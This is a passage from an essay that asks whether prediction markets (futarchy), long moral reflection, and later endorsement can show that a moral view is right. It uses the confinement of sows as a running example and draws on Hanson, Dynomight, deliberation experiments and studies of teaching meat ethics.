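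Officials also have to decide whether to measure the average welfare of pigs or the total. If a ban makes pork more expensive, farmers will probably keep fewer pigs. Suppose the ban would reduce the number of sows from 1,000 to 600 and raise the welfare of each sow from 2 to 3. Average welfare would rise by half, but total welfare would fall from 2,000 to 1,800. Hanson acknowledges a similar problem for people when he writes that some of the hardest choices in defining welfare may concern births and migration.

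### Can voters leave their beliefs at the door?

The economist Tyler Cowen, a colleague of Hanson's, objected to the division of labour itself. In *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007), on the blog Marginal Revolution, he wrote, "I don't think values and beliefs can be so easily separated." Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he did not disagree: "I never said fact-value separation was easy."

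Cowen gave no example, but the pig case includes several. A voter may want to give animals a low weight because they believe pigs feel very little. That belief is factual, but it enters through the vote, where nobody earns money by correcting it. The organisers could open a separate market on what pigs feel, but they would need a measurement to resolve it, and no instrument directly measures a pig's experience.

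Voters may also work backwards from the policy they want. Once the traders' estimates are public, everyone knows that the ban will pass only if w is above one sixth. Pork producers will campaign for 0.15 and their critics for 0.2, so the vote on values becomes a vote on the ban. Hanson's design offers some protection against this, because *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* recommends a single standard measure for nearly all major decisions. If pork producers get a weight of 0.15, it will also apply to policies on hens, fish and everything else in the animal index, so they can't easily choose it to win one dispute. Voters would have to treat similar cases alike, which ordinary legislation often doesn't require.

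But representatives would still need opinions about particular policies to choose the measure. Hanson expects them to start with something like GDP and improve it by comparing cases. Supporters of a change would point to real or imaginary choices where the new definition gives a better answer, and opponents to ones where it gives a worse answer. This is a reasonable way to make people's values more consistent. If they are surer that torturing dogs is wrong than about any number for w, they can use that judgment to constrain w. However, the market wouldn't help them decide which answers are better.

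Hanson mentions Peter McCluskey's suggestion that speculators also help choose the measure. Representatives would draw up hypothetical choices between national outcomes, and juries or the legislature would later decide a random sample of them. The official measure would be whichever formula speculators expected to predict these decisions with the fewest errors. This resembles auditing forecasts with a few slow judgments, and it has the same limit. If the juries don't care about pigs, the most accurate formula will give pigs no weight.

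Some people think that keeping a sow in a stall wrongs her, however the benefits and harms add up, and this objection does not fit into a welfare index. They could ask for a term that subtracts points for every sow in a stall. Hanson allows the measure to include actions that people consider bad in themselves, but he wants courts to strike out terms that are disguised policies, such as a huge bonus for building a particular road. A judge would have to decide which kind of term this was, and for these opponents it is both. If the judge allowed the term and the penalty were large enough, the market would have almost nothing left to estimate.

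In his main, more modest defence, Hanson argues that any consistent way of choosing policies has to combine all values into a single scale, and that a reform may leave the problem of "good voting on values" unsolved as long as it does not make it worse. In *Systems of governance built on prediction markets* (2023), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, he described democracy as a system for combining values and information, and said he wanted to change only the information part. This is a fair defence of futarchy as a reform of government, but it means that Hanson does not offer futarchy as a source of feedback on values.

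It is less clear that voting on values would work as well under futarchy as it does now. Cowen stressed that democracy also lets people express themselves and helps hold a society together, and Hanson accepts that people often vote to show what kind of person they are. Voting to give animals a high weight is an easy way to feel kind. Today's legislators might praise the sentiment without changing farming, but under futarchy the weight would affect every decision about farming. That would be an improvement if voters meant what they said, but a mistake if the meat they buy better reflects their real opinion.

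### Those who cannot vote

The sows cannot vote, so w depends on how generous voters are, and most voters eat pork. Foreigners, children and people not yet born are in a similar position. Hanson suggests, as an illustration, that a country might give a relative weight of 10% to any person anywhere, and 50% to allies, possible children and likely migrants. Voters could choose these weights or set them to zero.

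Suppose the slaveholding states of the American South had adopted futarchy in 1850, with only free men voting and a welfare measure that left out enslaved people. Traders might have correctly predicted that abolition would lower the measure. Decades of accurate forecasts would have made the government better at serving slaveholders, but would not have given anyone a reason to think that slavery was acceptable.

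A defender of futarchy can correctly answer that an ordinary legislature elected by the same men would also have kept slavery, as happened. This matters in choosing between forms of government. It does not help someone who wants to use the market's decisions as evidence about ethics, because that person needs to know whether the measure left anyone out.

### Measures that are easier to raise than welfare

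Even voters who care about pigs need something officials can count. Suppose the animal index relies mostly on shoulder ulcers and calluses. Replacing stalls with large pens would improve the sows' lives by 10 points and the index by 10. Putting rubber mats in the stalls would improve their lives by only 3 points but the index by 12, because mats prevent ulcers. If the costs were equal, traders would correctly bet that mats would raise the index more, and the government would adopt the worse policy.

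Hanson acknowledges that markets would magnify errors of this kind, because speculators profit from any rise in the measure, whether or not anyone is better off. He cites the proverbial Soviet factory whose managers were rewarded for the weight of their nails, and so made a few enormous ones. He replies that independent agencies could measure the same thing, with the median as the official figure, and that representatives could include things that are hard to measure, for example by having commissions rank the beauty of city centres. He also argues that people can game the target of any institution, including the votes that politicians now compete for.

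The median protects the measure against one careless or corrupt agency, but if all the agencies count ulcers, they will all overrate the mats. Random errors do little harm because traders can average over them, but the error from the mats always goes in the same direction.

Hanson's best answer is a second market that could veto the policy if it estimated that the policy would lower welfare *as representatives will define it a year later*. A vet who noticed the trick with the mats could bet that the representatives would soon correct the index. If traders agreed and expected the mats to do badly on the corrected index, they would block the policy before farmers bought any mats.

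This is the closest futarchy comes to rewarding people for finding mistakes in a society's values. The reward depends on representatives admitting the mistake within a year. They are fairly likely to do so for ulcers and mats, where the index missed something people already cared about. But a bettor who thought slavery was wrong in 1850 would have lost money in the veto market, because the slaveholders would not have revised their measure.

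### When a price reflects the circumstances of a ban

The estimates of −2 and +10 may themselves be wrong for a reason unrelated to ethics. Prices in the two markets reflect what traders expect if the ban passes and if it fails. But the situations in which it passes may differ from those in which it fails in many ways that the ban did not cause.

Suppose a government consults the markets but makes its own decision. The economy is equally likely to boom or slump, and without a ban the human index would be 80 in a boom and 60 in a slump. A ban lowers the index by 2 in either case. The government will pass the ban with probability 0.9 in a boom and 0.1 in a slump, since voters mind expensive pork less when they are prosperous. The average index is then 0.9 × 78 + 0.1 × 58 = 76 if the ban passes, and 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 60 = 62 if it fails. The ban would look from the prices as if it raises human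 welfare by 14 points, although it lowers welfare by 2.

Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, already list this problem as "decision selection bias". One of his remedies is to let the prices determine the decision, so that it cannot depend on anything the traders don't know. But *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a June 2025 blog post by Dynomight, argued that this does not work either.

Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People trade contracts that pay $1 for heads, and at the end the organiser flips only the coin with the higher price and cancels all trades on the other. On the available evidence, A is slightly more likely to land heads, but traders should pay more for B. If B turns out to always land heads, its buyers will win. If somebody discovers that it always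 lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip A, and B's buyers will get their money back.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, then ran this market, under a rule that the organiser would reveal the truth about coin B a day before the market closed. Traders quickly bid coin B up to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter.

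The high price did no harm in this test, because by the time of the decision everyone would know which kind of coin B was. Dynomight proposed another version in which a high price could do harm. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the organiser closes the market. If it is 2, the organiser reveals which kind of coin B is. Any other number changes nothing. The closing and the revelation are therefore equally likely to come first.

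Imagine 200 such markets in which B has the higher price unless someone learns that it always lands tails. In 100 of them, the market closes before traders learn the truth, so the organiser flips B and gets 59 heads. In the other 100, traders learn the truth first. The organiser flips B in 59 of those, getting heads each time, and cancels the trades in the remaining 41. The trades on B stand in 159 markets and pay out in 118, so a fair price is 118/159, or about 74 cents. At that price, traders would choose B over A whenever the market closed early. With these coins, the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the same calculation gives a price of 62 cents for a trick coin with just a 45% chance of landing heads, so traders would choose that coin over A as well.

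In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that the prices in both versions were badly biased and that relying on them would be a mistake. He traced the bias to new information that appears after traders set a price but before someone makes the decision. To avoid this, he advised organisers to announce the moment of decision shortly beforehand and let people with inside information trade. If organisers don't know when they will need to decide, they can hold a fresh market before each possible moment, with waiting as one of the options.

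By this point the two sides agree about the coins and differ mainly over how often real decisions resemble them. Dynomight compares conditional prices to observational statistics, which are useful but need sceptical handling. Hanson thinks organisers can usually prevent the bias. He seems right about a decision made at a fixed hour with no news just before it, but national policy fits those conditions less well. His own example of a rule for "clear" prices used two weeks of trading, during which a court ruling or an outbreak of pig disease could change what everyone expects.

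### Paying for forecasts about the road not taken

Cancelled trades create another problem, because traders can gain by changing the decision. Suppose a government will adopt whichever of two housing designs, pens or mats, has the higher forecast chance of halving the number of ulcers. The forecasts are 0.8 for pens, which is correct, and 0.5 for mats, but one trader knows the chance for mats is really 0.7. The organiser pays traders for reducing the expected Brier score of the forecast for the adopted design.

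If the trader reports 0.7, the government still chooses pens, cancels the trades on mats and pays the trader nothing. If the trader exaggerates by reporting 0.81 and nobody corrects it, the government chooses mats, the worse design. The forecast's expected squared error, excluding the part nobody can remove, falls from (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.040 to (0.81 − 0.7)² = 0.012, so the trader earns 0.028.

Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that this is a general problem for markets that pick the action with the highest forecast chance of success. They designed a scoring rule that gives a single expert good incentives, but found that when several people trade in turn, someone can always benefit from exaggerating.

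Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, solved this problem by making the decision partly random. Every option must have some chance of adoption, and the organiser increases the payments on unlikely options to compensate. Suppose the government follows the forecasts 95% of the time and chooses the other design 5% of the time, with payments on the less likely design multiplied by twenty. A forecaster who honestly reports 0.7 for mats now earns an expected 0.05 × 20 × 0.040, or 0.040. One who submits the exaggerated report still earns only 0.028 after the same kind of adjustment, so honesty has the higher expected payment. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, extended the method to markets where people buy and sell contracts. Traders' expected payoffs stay the same, but their actual payoffs may be distributed differently.

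Randomising also avoids a problem identified by Dynomight, who proved that no system of payments can always elicit people's true estimates if the organiser cancels all bets whenever the price falls below some level. When bets are cancelled, traders get the same refund whatever would have happened under the rejected policy. If the government sometimes adopts the less popular option, some of those bets go ahead.

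Deciding some cases at random means the government must sometimes do what it believes is worse. Hanson once suggested rolling two dice and, if both showed a one, flipping a coin to decide whether to change the policy. The organisers would look only at market prices for that case. In *Decision Selection Bias*, another post on Overcoming Bias, he proposes reducing this drawback by randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes the markets would otherwise have approved. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, but admits that the estimates of what happens with a change could still be biased.

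Whether it is acceptable to randomise is itself an ethical question. A company can easily accept a slightly worse office layout one time in twenty. But if confining pigs is a serious wrong, rejecting a ban by lottery means allowing that wrong to continue so that future prices will be more accurate. Randomising could also impose a policy that violates somebody's rights. Voters would need to decide which policies to exempt from randomising, and they would lose its protection for those policies.

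### Tests where everyone agrees on the goal

People have tried small versions of futarchy where the measure of success was hardly in dispute. In another test on Manifold in 2025, users played rock-paper-scissors against a player called Tumbles. He secretly fixed his move before each round, and users then traded on which reply would give them the best chance of winning the match. They played the option with the highest price. Tumbles could also trade until 12 hours before the end of each round, so he could try to mislead them. The market won 4–3. A result that close could be luck, and the newsletter did not consider it a meaningful test of futarchy.

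Organisations that manage cryptocurrencies have used markets to make real decisions. MetaDAO, which runs on the Solana blockchain, accepts or rejects proposals according to their expected effect on the price of a token. In 2025 Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, used play-money markets to choose projects for grants, and judged success by growth in the value of the assets users had deposited in the projects.

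A token's price is a convenient measure because its holders mostly want it to rise. But *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a proposal's author could raise the price conditional on the proposal passing without creating corresponding value for the holders. Its remedies require people to review proposals, so such a system can't run entirely by itself. These organisations are testing whether traders can predict the effects of decisions and resist manipulation, but their tests can't show whether a vote gives the right weight to someone who holds no tokens.

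Hanson recommends trying futarchy in companies first, where the share price can serve as the measure. For a country, he suggests that the measure might be the price of citizenship, if people could buy and sell it. A ban on confining sows could raise or lower that price, depending on how potential citizens felt about pigs and pork. The sows' welfare would affect the price only if someone willing to pay for citizenship cared about it.

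### Letting later generations set the weight

Representatives could try to correct their own blind spots by making the approval of later generations part of the measure. Hanson proposes a version of this because officials could never finish measuring welfare if it were defined as a discounted average over the indefinite future. He suggests using the next twenty years plus some weight on welfare "as it will be officially defined twenty years hence", or combining this year's welfare with next year's definition of total welfare.

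The second formula gives people in later years a surprising amount of control over today's measure of welfare. Suppose total welfare is 3% this year's welfare and 97% next year's total, as next year's people define it, and each later year's total is defined the same way. Then 0.97²⁰, or 54%, of today's total depends on definitions made twenty or more years from now, and 22% depends on definitions made fifty or more years from now.

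In the pig example, suppose the weight on animals is 0.1 now and traders expect it to rise to 0.3 in twenty years. With the same two effects, the ban changes measured welfare by −0.8 in each of the first twenty years and by +1.6 in each later year. The combined change is 0.46 × (−0.8) + 0.54 × 1.6, or about +0.5. The ban therefore passes today, although today's voters give animals too little weight to support it. If traders instead expected the weight to fall to zero, a ban that today's voters supported could fail.

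In this version of futarchy, the market supplies w, but only as a prediction of what later voters will choose. The bridge premise is then that later voters will weigh pigs better, the same premise that forecasts of moral opinion need. The speed of the change also matters more than before, because the decision depends on when traders expect the weight to rise as well as how far.

Choosing policies by their forecast approval is riskier than only publishing the forecast. A published forecast may influence opinion by accident, but a market that selects policies for their effect on approval will favour any policy that makes later people easier to please. Suppose traders expect 60% of adults in 2076 to approve of today's decisions about farming if the country bans confinement, and 75% to approve if it keeps confinement and adds weekly school lessons on the virtues of modern farms. The market will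 choose confinement and the lessons, even if nobody manipulates the prices or lies about their beliefs.

Hanson's rules forbid policies that "substantially and systematically influence how welfare is defined or measured". If approval in 2076 is the measure, a court could easily strike out the school lessons but would have more trouble with the ban itself. People who grow up without seeing a sow in a stall may find the idea disgusting, while people who grow up with stalls may hardly notice them, so either policy could help produce a generation that approves of it. Nearly every decision about schools, immigration or broadcasting also affects later opinion. A court that applied the rule strictly would therefore have to take most important decisions away from the market, while a lenient court would let the market choose policies that shape the approval used to judge them.

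There may also be no later generation to ask. Hanson notes that betting markets assume somebody will be around to pay the winners, so their prices leave out the possibility that everyone dies. A policy that would slightly please the people of 2076 could still have the higher price even if it created a serious risk that nobody would be alive then. He proposes that officials estimate afterwards how close the country came to destruction, and that the welfare measure include those estimates. Representatives would still have to vote on how bad it would be if nobody survived.

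## Is surviving long reflection a sign that a moral view is right?

A survey in 2076 would record what people think at one moment. It wouldn't show whether those who condemn pig confinement had held that view through decades of argument or adopted it the month before. Another proposal is to follow moral views over a long period and trust those people still hold after hearing critics' objections. The bridge premise is that these views are more likely to be right than the ones people give up.

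### From Homer to a million years of thought

David Hume described a test of this kind for art. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), he observed that readers in Paris and London still admired Homer, who had pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but Homer's reputation had outlasted changes of government, religion and language. Hume still thought some of Homer's heroes lacked humanity and decency, and he counted this as a fault in the poems. He did not treat Homer's lasting reputation as evidence that the heroes' morals were good.

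In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined the truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". His example was the speed of light, which scientists measure in several unrelated ways. As each method improves, the results move closer together. Peirce also admitted that human perversity might keep everyone attached to an arbitrary opinion for as long as the species lasts. He did not think this would make the opinion true, because people would not have reached it by investigating far enough. So even on his view, an opinion's survival in the actual world is only a sign that it is true.

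The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a long reflection for humanity. It would begin once people had made themselves reasonably safe from extinction, and end before they began irreversible projects such as settling other star systems. Ord has suggested it might take centuries or more, and MacAskill has mentioned a million years. Nobody can observe its result now, so anyone who wants feedback sooner has to look at how views fare over months or decades.

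### What a record would have to contain

Suppose an organiser follows 1,000 adults and finds that 600 condemn pig confinement in 2030 and 600 condemn it in 2040. They may be the same 600 people, unmoved by ten years of debate, or 200 may have abandoned the view while 200 others adopted it. To tell the difference, the organiser needs to know what each person believed at each date, which arguments they met and in what order, and when and in which direction they changed their minds. A record of other events at the time, such as a new job or a jump in the price of pork, would help explain the changes.

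Dropouts can also distort the result. If 160 of the 400 people who accept confinement get tired of the questions and stop answering, the share who condemn it rises from 60% to 71%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

A simple model shows how little the final share reveals. Each year, 2% of the people who reject a view adopt it, and 6% of those who hold it drop it:

next year's share = this year's share + 0.02 × (1 − this year's share) − 0.06 × this year's share

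The share stops changing when as many people join as leave, which happens at 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.06), or 25%. The distance from 25% shrinks by 8% a year, so it halves about every eight years.

| Share at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 37% | 26% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 5% | 16% | 21% | 25% |

A country where nearly everyone held the view at first and one where hardly anyone did would have almost the same level of support for it after fifty years. The model contains only two switching rates and nothing about whether the view is true, so this convergence would not show that the two societies had discovered the same truth. The view also survives indefinitely at 25% support, although only about 5% of the people who hold it today would keep it continuously for fifty years.

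The reasons people switch matter. In the pig case, the 2% who start condemning confinement each year might all have been persuaded by an argument. Of the 6% who stop, perhaps one percentage point comes from people who found a good objection, three from people who were tired of the friction their view caused at dinner, and two from people who married into farming families. If the organiser counts only changes that followed an argument, the rates become 2% and 1%, and the long-run share who condemn confinement rises from 25% to 67%.

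That correction requires judging which causes of belief are good. A defender of confinement could say that people who marry into farming families learn what the work is like, so their change of mind should count. People's own explanations aren't enough to decide this, since someone who gave in to social pressure may sincerely remember being convinced.

Pressure to conform can also preserve whichever view started ahead. If two views start with 51% and 49% support, and each year 5% of the minority join the majority while nobody moves the other way, the minority view will be down to about 4% after fifty years. The surviving view would have an impressive record of withstanding criticism only because it started two percentage points ahead.

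### A weekend in Dallas, ten months later

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend at a Dallas hotel discussing the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. They read balanced briefing materials, met in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned experts with opposing views. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) compared them with a control group of 844 voters who answered nearly the same questionnaires but did not take part.

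Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the event, called America in One Room. Democrats and Republicans started far apart on 26 of the proposals, with many at opposite ends of the scale. The parties moved significantly closer on 20 of these. Participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four subjects, so the weekend did not push everyone towards one party. The control group hardly changed.

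When the researchers asked about the policies again ten months later, participants had moved much of the way back to their old views. Compared with the control group, the effect on their policy opinions seemed to have disappeared. According to PolicyEd, which published a summary of the project, participants' feelings towards the opposing party had mostly reverted too.

Their voting intentions did differ shortly before the 2020 election, when Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 among the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress and to think their political opinions worth hearing.

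If survival is the test, it is unclear which set of policy views failed. Fishkin and colleagues argue that a government should consult the views people hold just after deliberating, because the arguments are still fresh, whereas later memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news sources. But a sceptic could say that people went along with a pleasant group in a hotel and recovered their own judgment at home. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by giving participants the briefing materials again after ten months. If participants then returned to the views they held at the end of the weekend, forgetting would be the better explanation.

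### Students who learned about meat

Several experiments have tracked what students do after a class on eating meat, which is close to the question about the pigs. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) covers 1,143 philosophy students at a Californian university. One group read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat from factory farms and discussed it for 50 minutes. The other did the same with an article on giving to charity.

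In a questionnaire about a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The effect lasted at least several weeks. The result surprised Eric Schwitzgebel, who had predicted no difference in what students bought.

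It is harder to say what persuaded the students. All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians. In one assistant's classes, 59% of students agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, but in another's only 27% did. Condemning factory-farmed meat also correlated only weakly (−0.13) with the share of a student's purchases that contained it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that argument, emotion and social influence may all have played a part.

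Their next study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), used both vegetarian and meat-eating teaching assistants and showed a film of factory farms in about half the classes. Among students who answered both questionnaires, agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. The film made no detectable difference to opinion, and students whose assistants said they ate meat also became more critical of eating it. This is some evidence that the article and discussion influenced students independently of shocking images or a vegetarian teacher.

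Students still visibly influenced each other when they could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day. The share who pledged ranged from 5% in one class to 79% in another. One assistant reported that a student had stood up and announced a pledge, which seemed to encourage the others. The researchers had hoped to look for effects after a year or more, but the pandemic prevented it.

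*Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante, 2023) has the longest record. It covers 213 students at another Californian college, 102 of whom had heard a 50-minute talk about meat. About 25 minutes of the talk were on climate change and 20 on health, and it ended with an appeal to eat less meat. Across more than 100,000 meals in three years, the talk reduced the chance that a meal contained meat by 5.6 percentage points relative to the control group.

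| Reduction in meat meals, in percentage points | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 213 students at the start | 4.6 | 6.4 | 9.7 |
| The 145 who bought meals in all three years | 7.5 | 7.9 | 9.7 |

In the upper row, the talk seems to become more persuasive with time. The lower row shows that much of this apparent growth occurred because older students, who seem to have responded less, graduated. There is also some doubt about the first year. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an earlier paper on the same experiment, in which meat purchases fell after the talk and then slowly returned to about their old level by the end of the year.

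If the effect did last three years, it is impressive for a single class. But Jalil and colleagues measured meals, and a habit can persist without further thought about the reasons for it. A student who got used to the bean curry in the first month may have just kept ordering it. The policy opinions from Dallas had to survive a bitter election campaign, while the students returned to a canteen that offered a vegetarian dish at every station. These different surroundings may explain why the change in diet lasted and the change in opinions did not, whatever the quality of the arguments.

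### Philosophers as a test case

According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, professional philosophers who write about meat widely, though not unanimously, agree that it is morally better for a typical North American to eat less meat from factory farms. This may be the closest we have to a conclusion reached through long reflection about factory-farmed pigs, and it deserves some weight because these philosophers have spent years looking for flaws in the arguments.

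Experts can also agree on a moral question because of who chose to study it. Suppose 250 of 1,000 philosophy students already condemn factory farming. If one in 25 of them specialises in the subject, and only one in 250 of the other students does, 10 of the 13 specialists will condemn it without anyone having changed their mind. A record of their opinions before they specialised would show how much of the consensus came from reflection.

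The PhilPapers surveys allow some comparisons of this kind. The first, in 2009, asked 931 philosophers at 99 departments about 30 philosophical questions, and a second followed in 2020. The website PhilPeople compares the two surveys' results for similar groups of leading departments, for the same departments, and for the same people.

The choice of comparison matters because departments replace their staff. Suppose that 40% of philosophers accepted a view in 2009, and that over the next eleven years a representative third of them retired and 70% of their replacements accepted the view. Support would rise to 50% even if nobody had reconsidered anything. Comparing departments would show this rise, while comparing the same people's answers would show no change. Hiring committees may have chosen the newcomers for their better reasoning, but they may also have chosen people who shared a fashionable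 outlook.

Even the comparison between the same people would miss changes that cancelled out, unless a researcher linked each person's two answers.

### When agreement from different starting points is evidence

*Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (Chalmers, 2015) measures progress by convergence to the truth on the big questions of philosophy. Nobody can directly check whether a moral consensus is true, so the case for long reflection depends on whether agreement is evidence of truth.

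Surviving long reflection is sometimes a sign that a moral view is right. Suppose three isolated societies start with different views on a question with ten possible answers, and reach the same answer after centuries of debate. If reflection moved opinion at random, the chance of this would be 1 in 100. If it led each society to the true answer 70% of the time, the chance would be about 34%. The agreement therefore favours the second explanation by about 34 to 1, which is a strong argument against the view that moral opinion changes at random.

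The calculation comes out the same, however, if something other than the truth pulls each society towards one answer 70% of the time. A bias that all humans share or an economy that rewards certain opinions would have this effect. We can't tell from the societies' agreement whether it comes from one of these causes or from a shared ability to recognise moral facts. Peirce's measurements of light are better evidence because the methods had little in common apart from the light.

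Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers why much of the world has moved towards liberal and democratic values. Perhaps one wave of change happened to win, and values today would be more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Another possibility is that liberal societies do better economically under present conditions, which may not last. Countries may also have adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely. None of these explanations implies that people were getting closer to the truth.

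A view can also last longer than the pressure that produced it. The essay cites the Mormon Church, which defended polygamy for much of the nineteenth century, until pressure from the US government led its president to announce in 1890 that God now forbade the practice. Most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy. Their disapproval is presumably sincere and may well be right, but its survival for more than a century is poor evidence that reflection produced it.

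MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many past improvements happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. Pigs and other farm animals can't do this. Even someone who trusts the process that ended slavery therefore has reason to doubt that it would correct a mistake about sows. Confinement has survived decades of debate, but that is weaker evidence in its favour than it would be if the sows could take part.

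### The order in which people meet the arguments

Two people can hear the same arguments and reach opposite conclusions because they heard them in a different order. Suppose each person has a score, which starts at zero and is positive if they condemn confining sows. An argument about the sows' suffering adds 3 points, and one about cheap food and farmers' livelihoods subtracts 3, but people give only half weight to arguments against the side they are already on. Someone who hears about the suffering first goes to 3 and then falls to 1.5. Someone who hears about the farmers first goes to −3 and then rises to −1.5. Both have considered both arguments, and each can truthfully claim that their view survived the best argument against it.

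The order of the arguments would not affect an ideal reasoner who treated them as fixed pieces of evidence. If one argument triples the odds that confinement is wrong and the other divides them by three, the odds end where they began in either order. But being affected by order is not always a mistake. A person who has learned what a sow can feel may then understand the point about farmers' livelihoods differently, and perhaps better.

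An organiser can measure the effect of order by randomly assigning people to two groups that hear the same arguments in different orders. If 80% of one group and 30% of the other end up condemning confinement, their verdicts mostly reflect the order in which they heard the arguments. The organiser could then take both groups through all the arguments again. If the gap closed, longer reflection would have removed the effect of order. If it remained, more time would probably not help.

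Humanity as a whole cannot run such an experiment, because people who share books, schools and news encounter arguments in roughly the same order. Separate communities would give more independent results, but each would need to remain ignorant of the others' best ideas.

### Whether reflection would converge at all

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that present agreement would survive much longer reflection. They compare people to walkers who set out from the same spot. After ten metres the walkers are close together whatever direction each has taken, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction will have left them far apart. People today may agree about health and prosperity mainly because these are useful for almost any goal, and may disagree more once they have plenty of both.

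In the essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people, under reasonably good conditions, would discover what makes the future good and also want to bring it about. They think people are more likely to reach the same beliefs if moral realism is true. But people might find the truth strange and might refuse to act on it. If moral beliefs do motivate people, some may prefer not to learn the truth. A pig farmer who suspects that an honest inquiry would end in closing the farm has a reason not to begin one, and would be missing from a record of people who volunteered to reflect.

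The essay argues that if moral truth instead depends on what each person would value after reflection, there is little reason to expect different people to agree, because facts and logic leave some choices open. It calls these choices "free parameters". Even two people who want as much happiness as possible would have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

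These are good reasons to doubt that everyone would agree on an ideal future. They matter less in the case of the pigs, because people can disagree about the best possible experience and still agree that a sow should be able to turn around. Forethought also accepts that many moral disputes rest on factual errors or on reasoning mistakes that people would recognise once someone pointed them out, and that advanced AI could help remove both. Long reflection might therefore settle many practical questions without producing a shared moral theory or agreement on how much weight to give a pig's suffering.

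### Hanson's objection to stopping the world

A long reflection would also change the society that carries it out. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that small choices about where to live, what to build and whom to admire add up within decades to changes that nobody can practically reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson thinks an institution with that much power would amount to a world government.

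Hanson also expects people to get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and to come to see it as ideal. This would be a form of contamination, because living under an institution set up to find out what people value would lead them to value the institution itself. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, such as 90% agreement, an 11% minority whose careers depended on it could keep it going forever. The views the institution favoured would survive partly because people who challenged them had nowhere else to go.

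Defenders have replied that people could go on changing their cities, customs and technology during a long reflection, as long as they avoided the few irreversible steps and kept some commitment to finding the truth. Hanson answers that, with enough resources, people could reverse almost anything except extinction. A ban on strictly irreversible steps would therefore prevent very little, and a broader ban would bring back the world government.

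Another reply is that for most of history life changed very little from one century to the next, so a slower world may be less unnatural than Hanson suggests. That is true, but those societies did not have to stop anyone from using technology they already had. The most persuasive reply is that even a clumsy pause might be better than none if competition between companies and states would otherwise fix humanity's future within a few decades. This would justify a delay, but it would not show that the views that survived it were right.

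A smaller long reflection could avoid world government. Several thousand volunteers in different countries could study moral questions for decades while everyone else carried on as usual, and researchers could record every change of mind. Outsiders could challenge their conclusions, a check that Hanson's static world would lack. But farmers and legislators would still have to decide what to do with the sows in the meantime. Keeping them in stalls until the volunteers agree would favour one side of the dispute, and so would releasing them.

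## Does endorsement in hindsight show that a conclusion was right?

Farmers and legislators who have to act before anyone has finished reflecting can ask people to judge the decision afterwards, for example when they have lived under a ban on confinement for five years. Endorsement in hindsight is useful only if living with a decision makes people better judges of it. They do learn things they could only guess at before, such as how much more they would pay for pork and whether they would mind. But the decision may also have changed the people judging it.

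### Consent that comes later

Philosophers have discussed later approval mostly in connection with paternalism, where one person overrides another for that person's own good. In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin (1971) compared a parent's restrictions to a wager that the child will eventually recognise their wisdom. He called this "future-oriented consent" in a passage that Chwang quotes in a defence of later consent. Rosemary Carter (1977) built a fuller theory on the idea in *Justifying Paternalism*. She holds that interference can be justified if the person consented beforehand, consents afterwards, or would consent afterwards if asked or told a relevant fact.

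A successful brainwasher also gets people's consent afterwards, so a theory that relies on later consent needs a rule to exclude approval that the interference itself produced. That rule must not depend on whether the interference was right.

Later disapproval is not decisive either. In John Stuart Mill's example, someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and a passer-by pulls them back because there is no time for a warning. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that the passer-by acted rightly even if the person later condemns the rescue, so long as nobody could have known they would object. The complaint is a reason not to interfere with that person again.

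### What psychiatric patients say afterwards

Most of the evidence on later consent comes from compulsory psychiatric care. In the 1970s, the psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed what he called the "thank you" theory, that patients who refuse treatment may later be grateful that doctors overrode them. Doctors have a stake in this theory. The editorial *The Challenge to Psychiatry as Society's Agent for Mental Illness Treatment* observes that nothing reassures psychiatrists who have used this power as much as a patient's gratitude.

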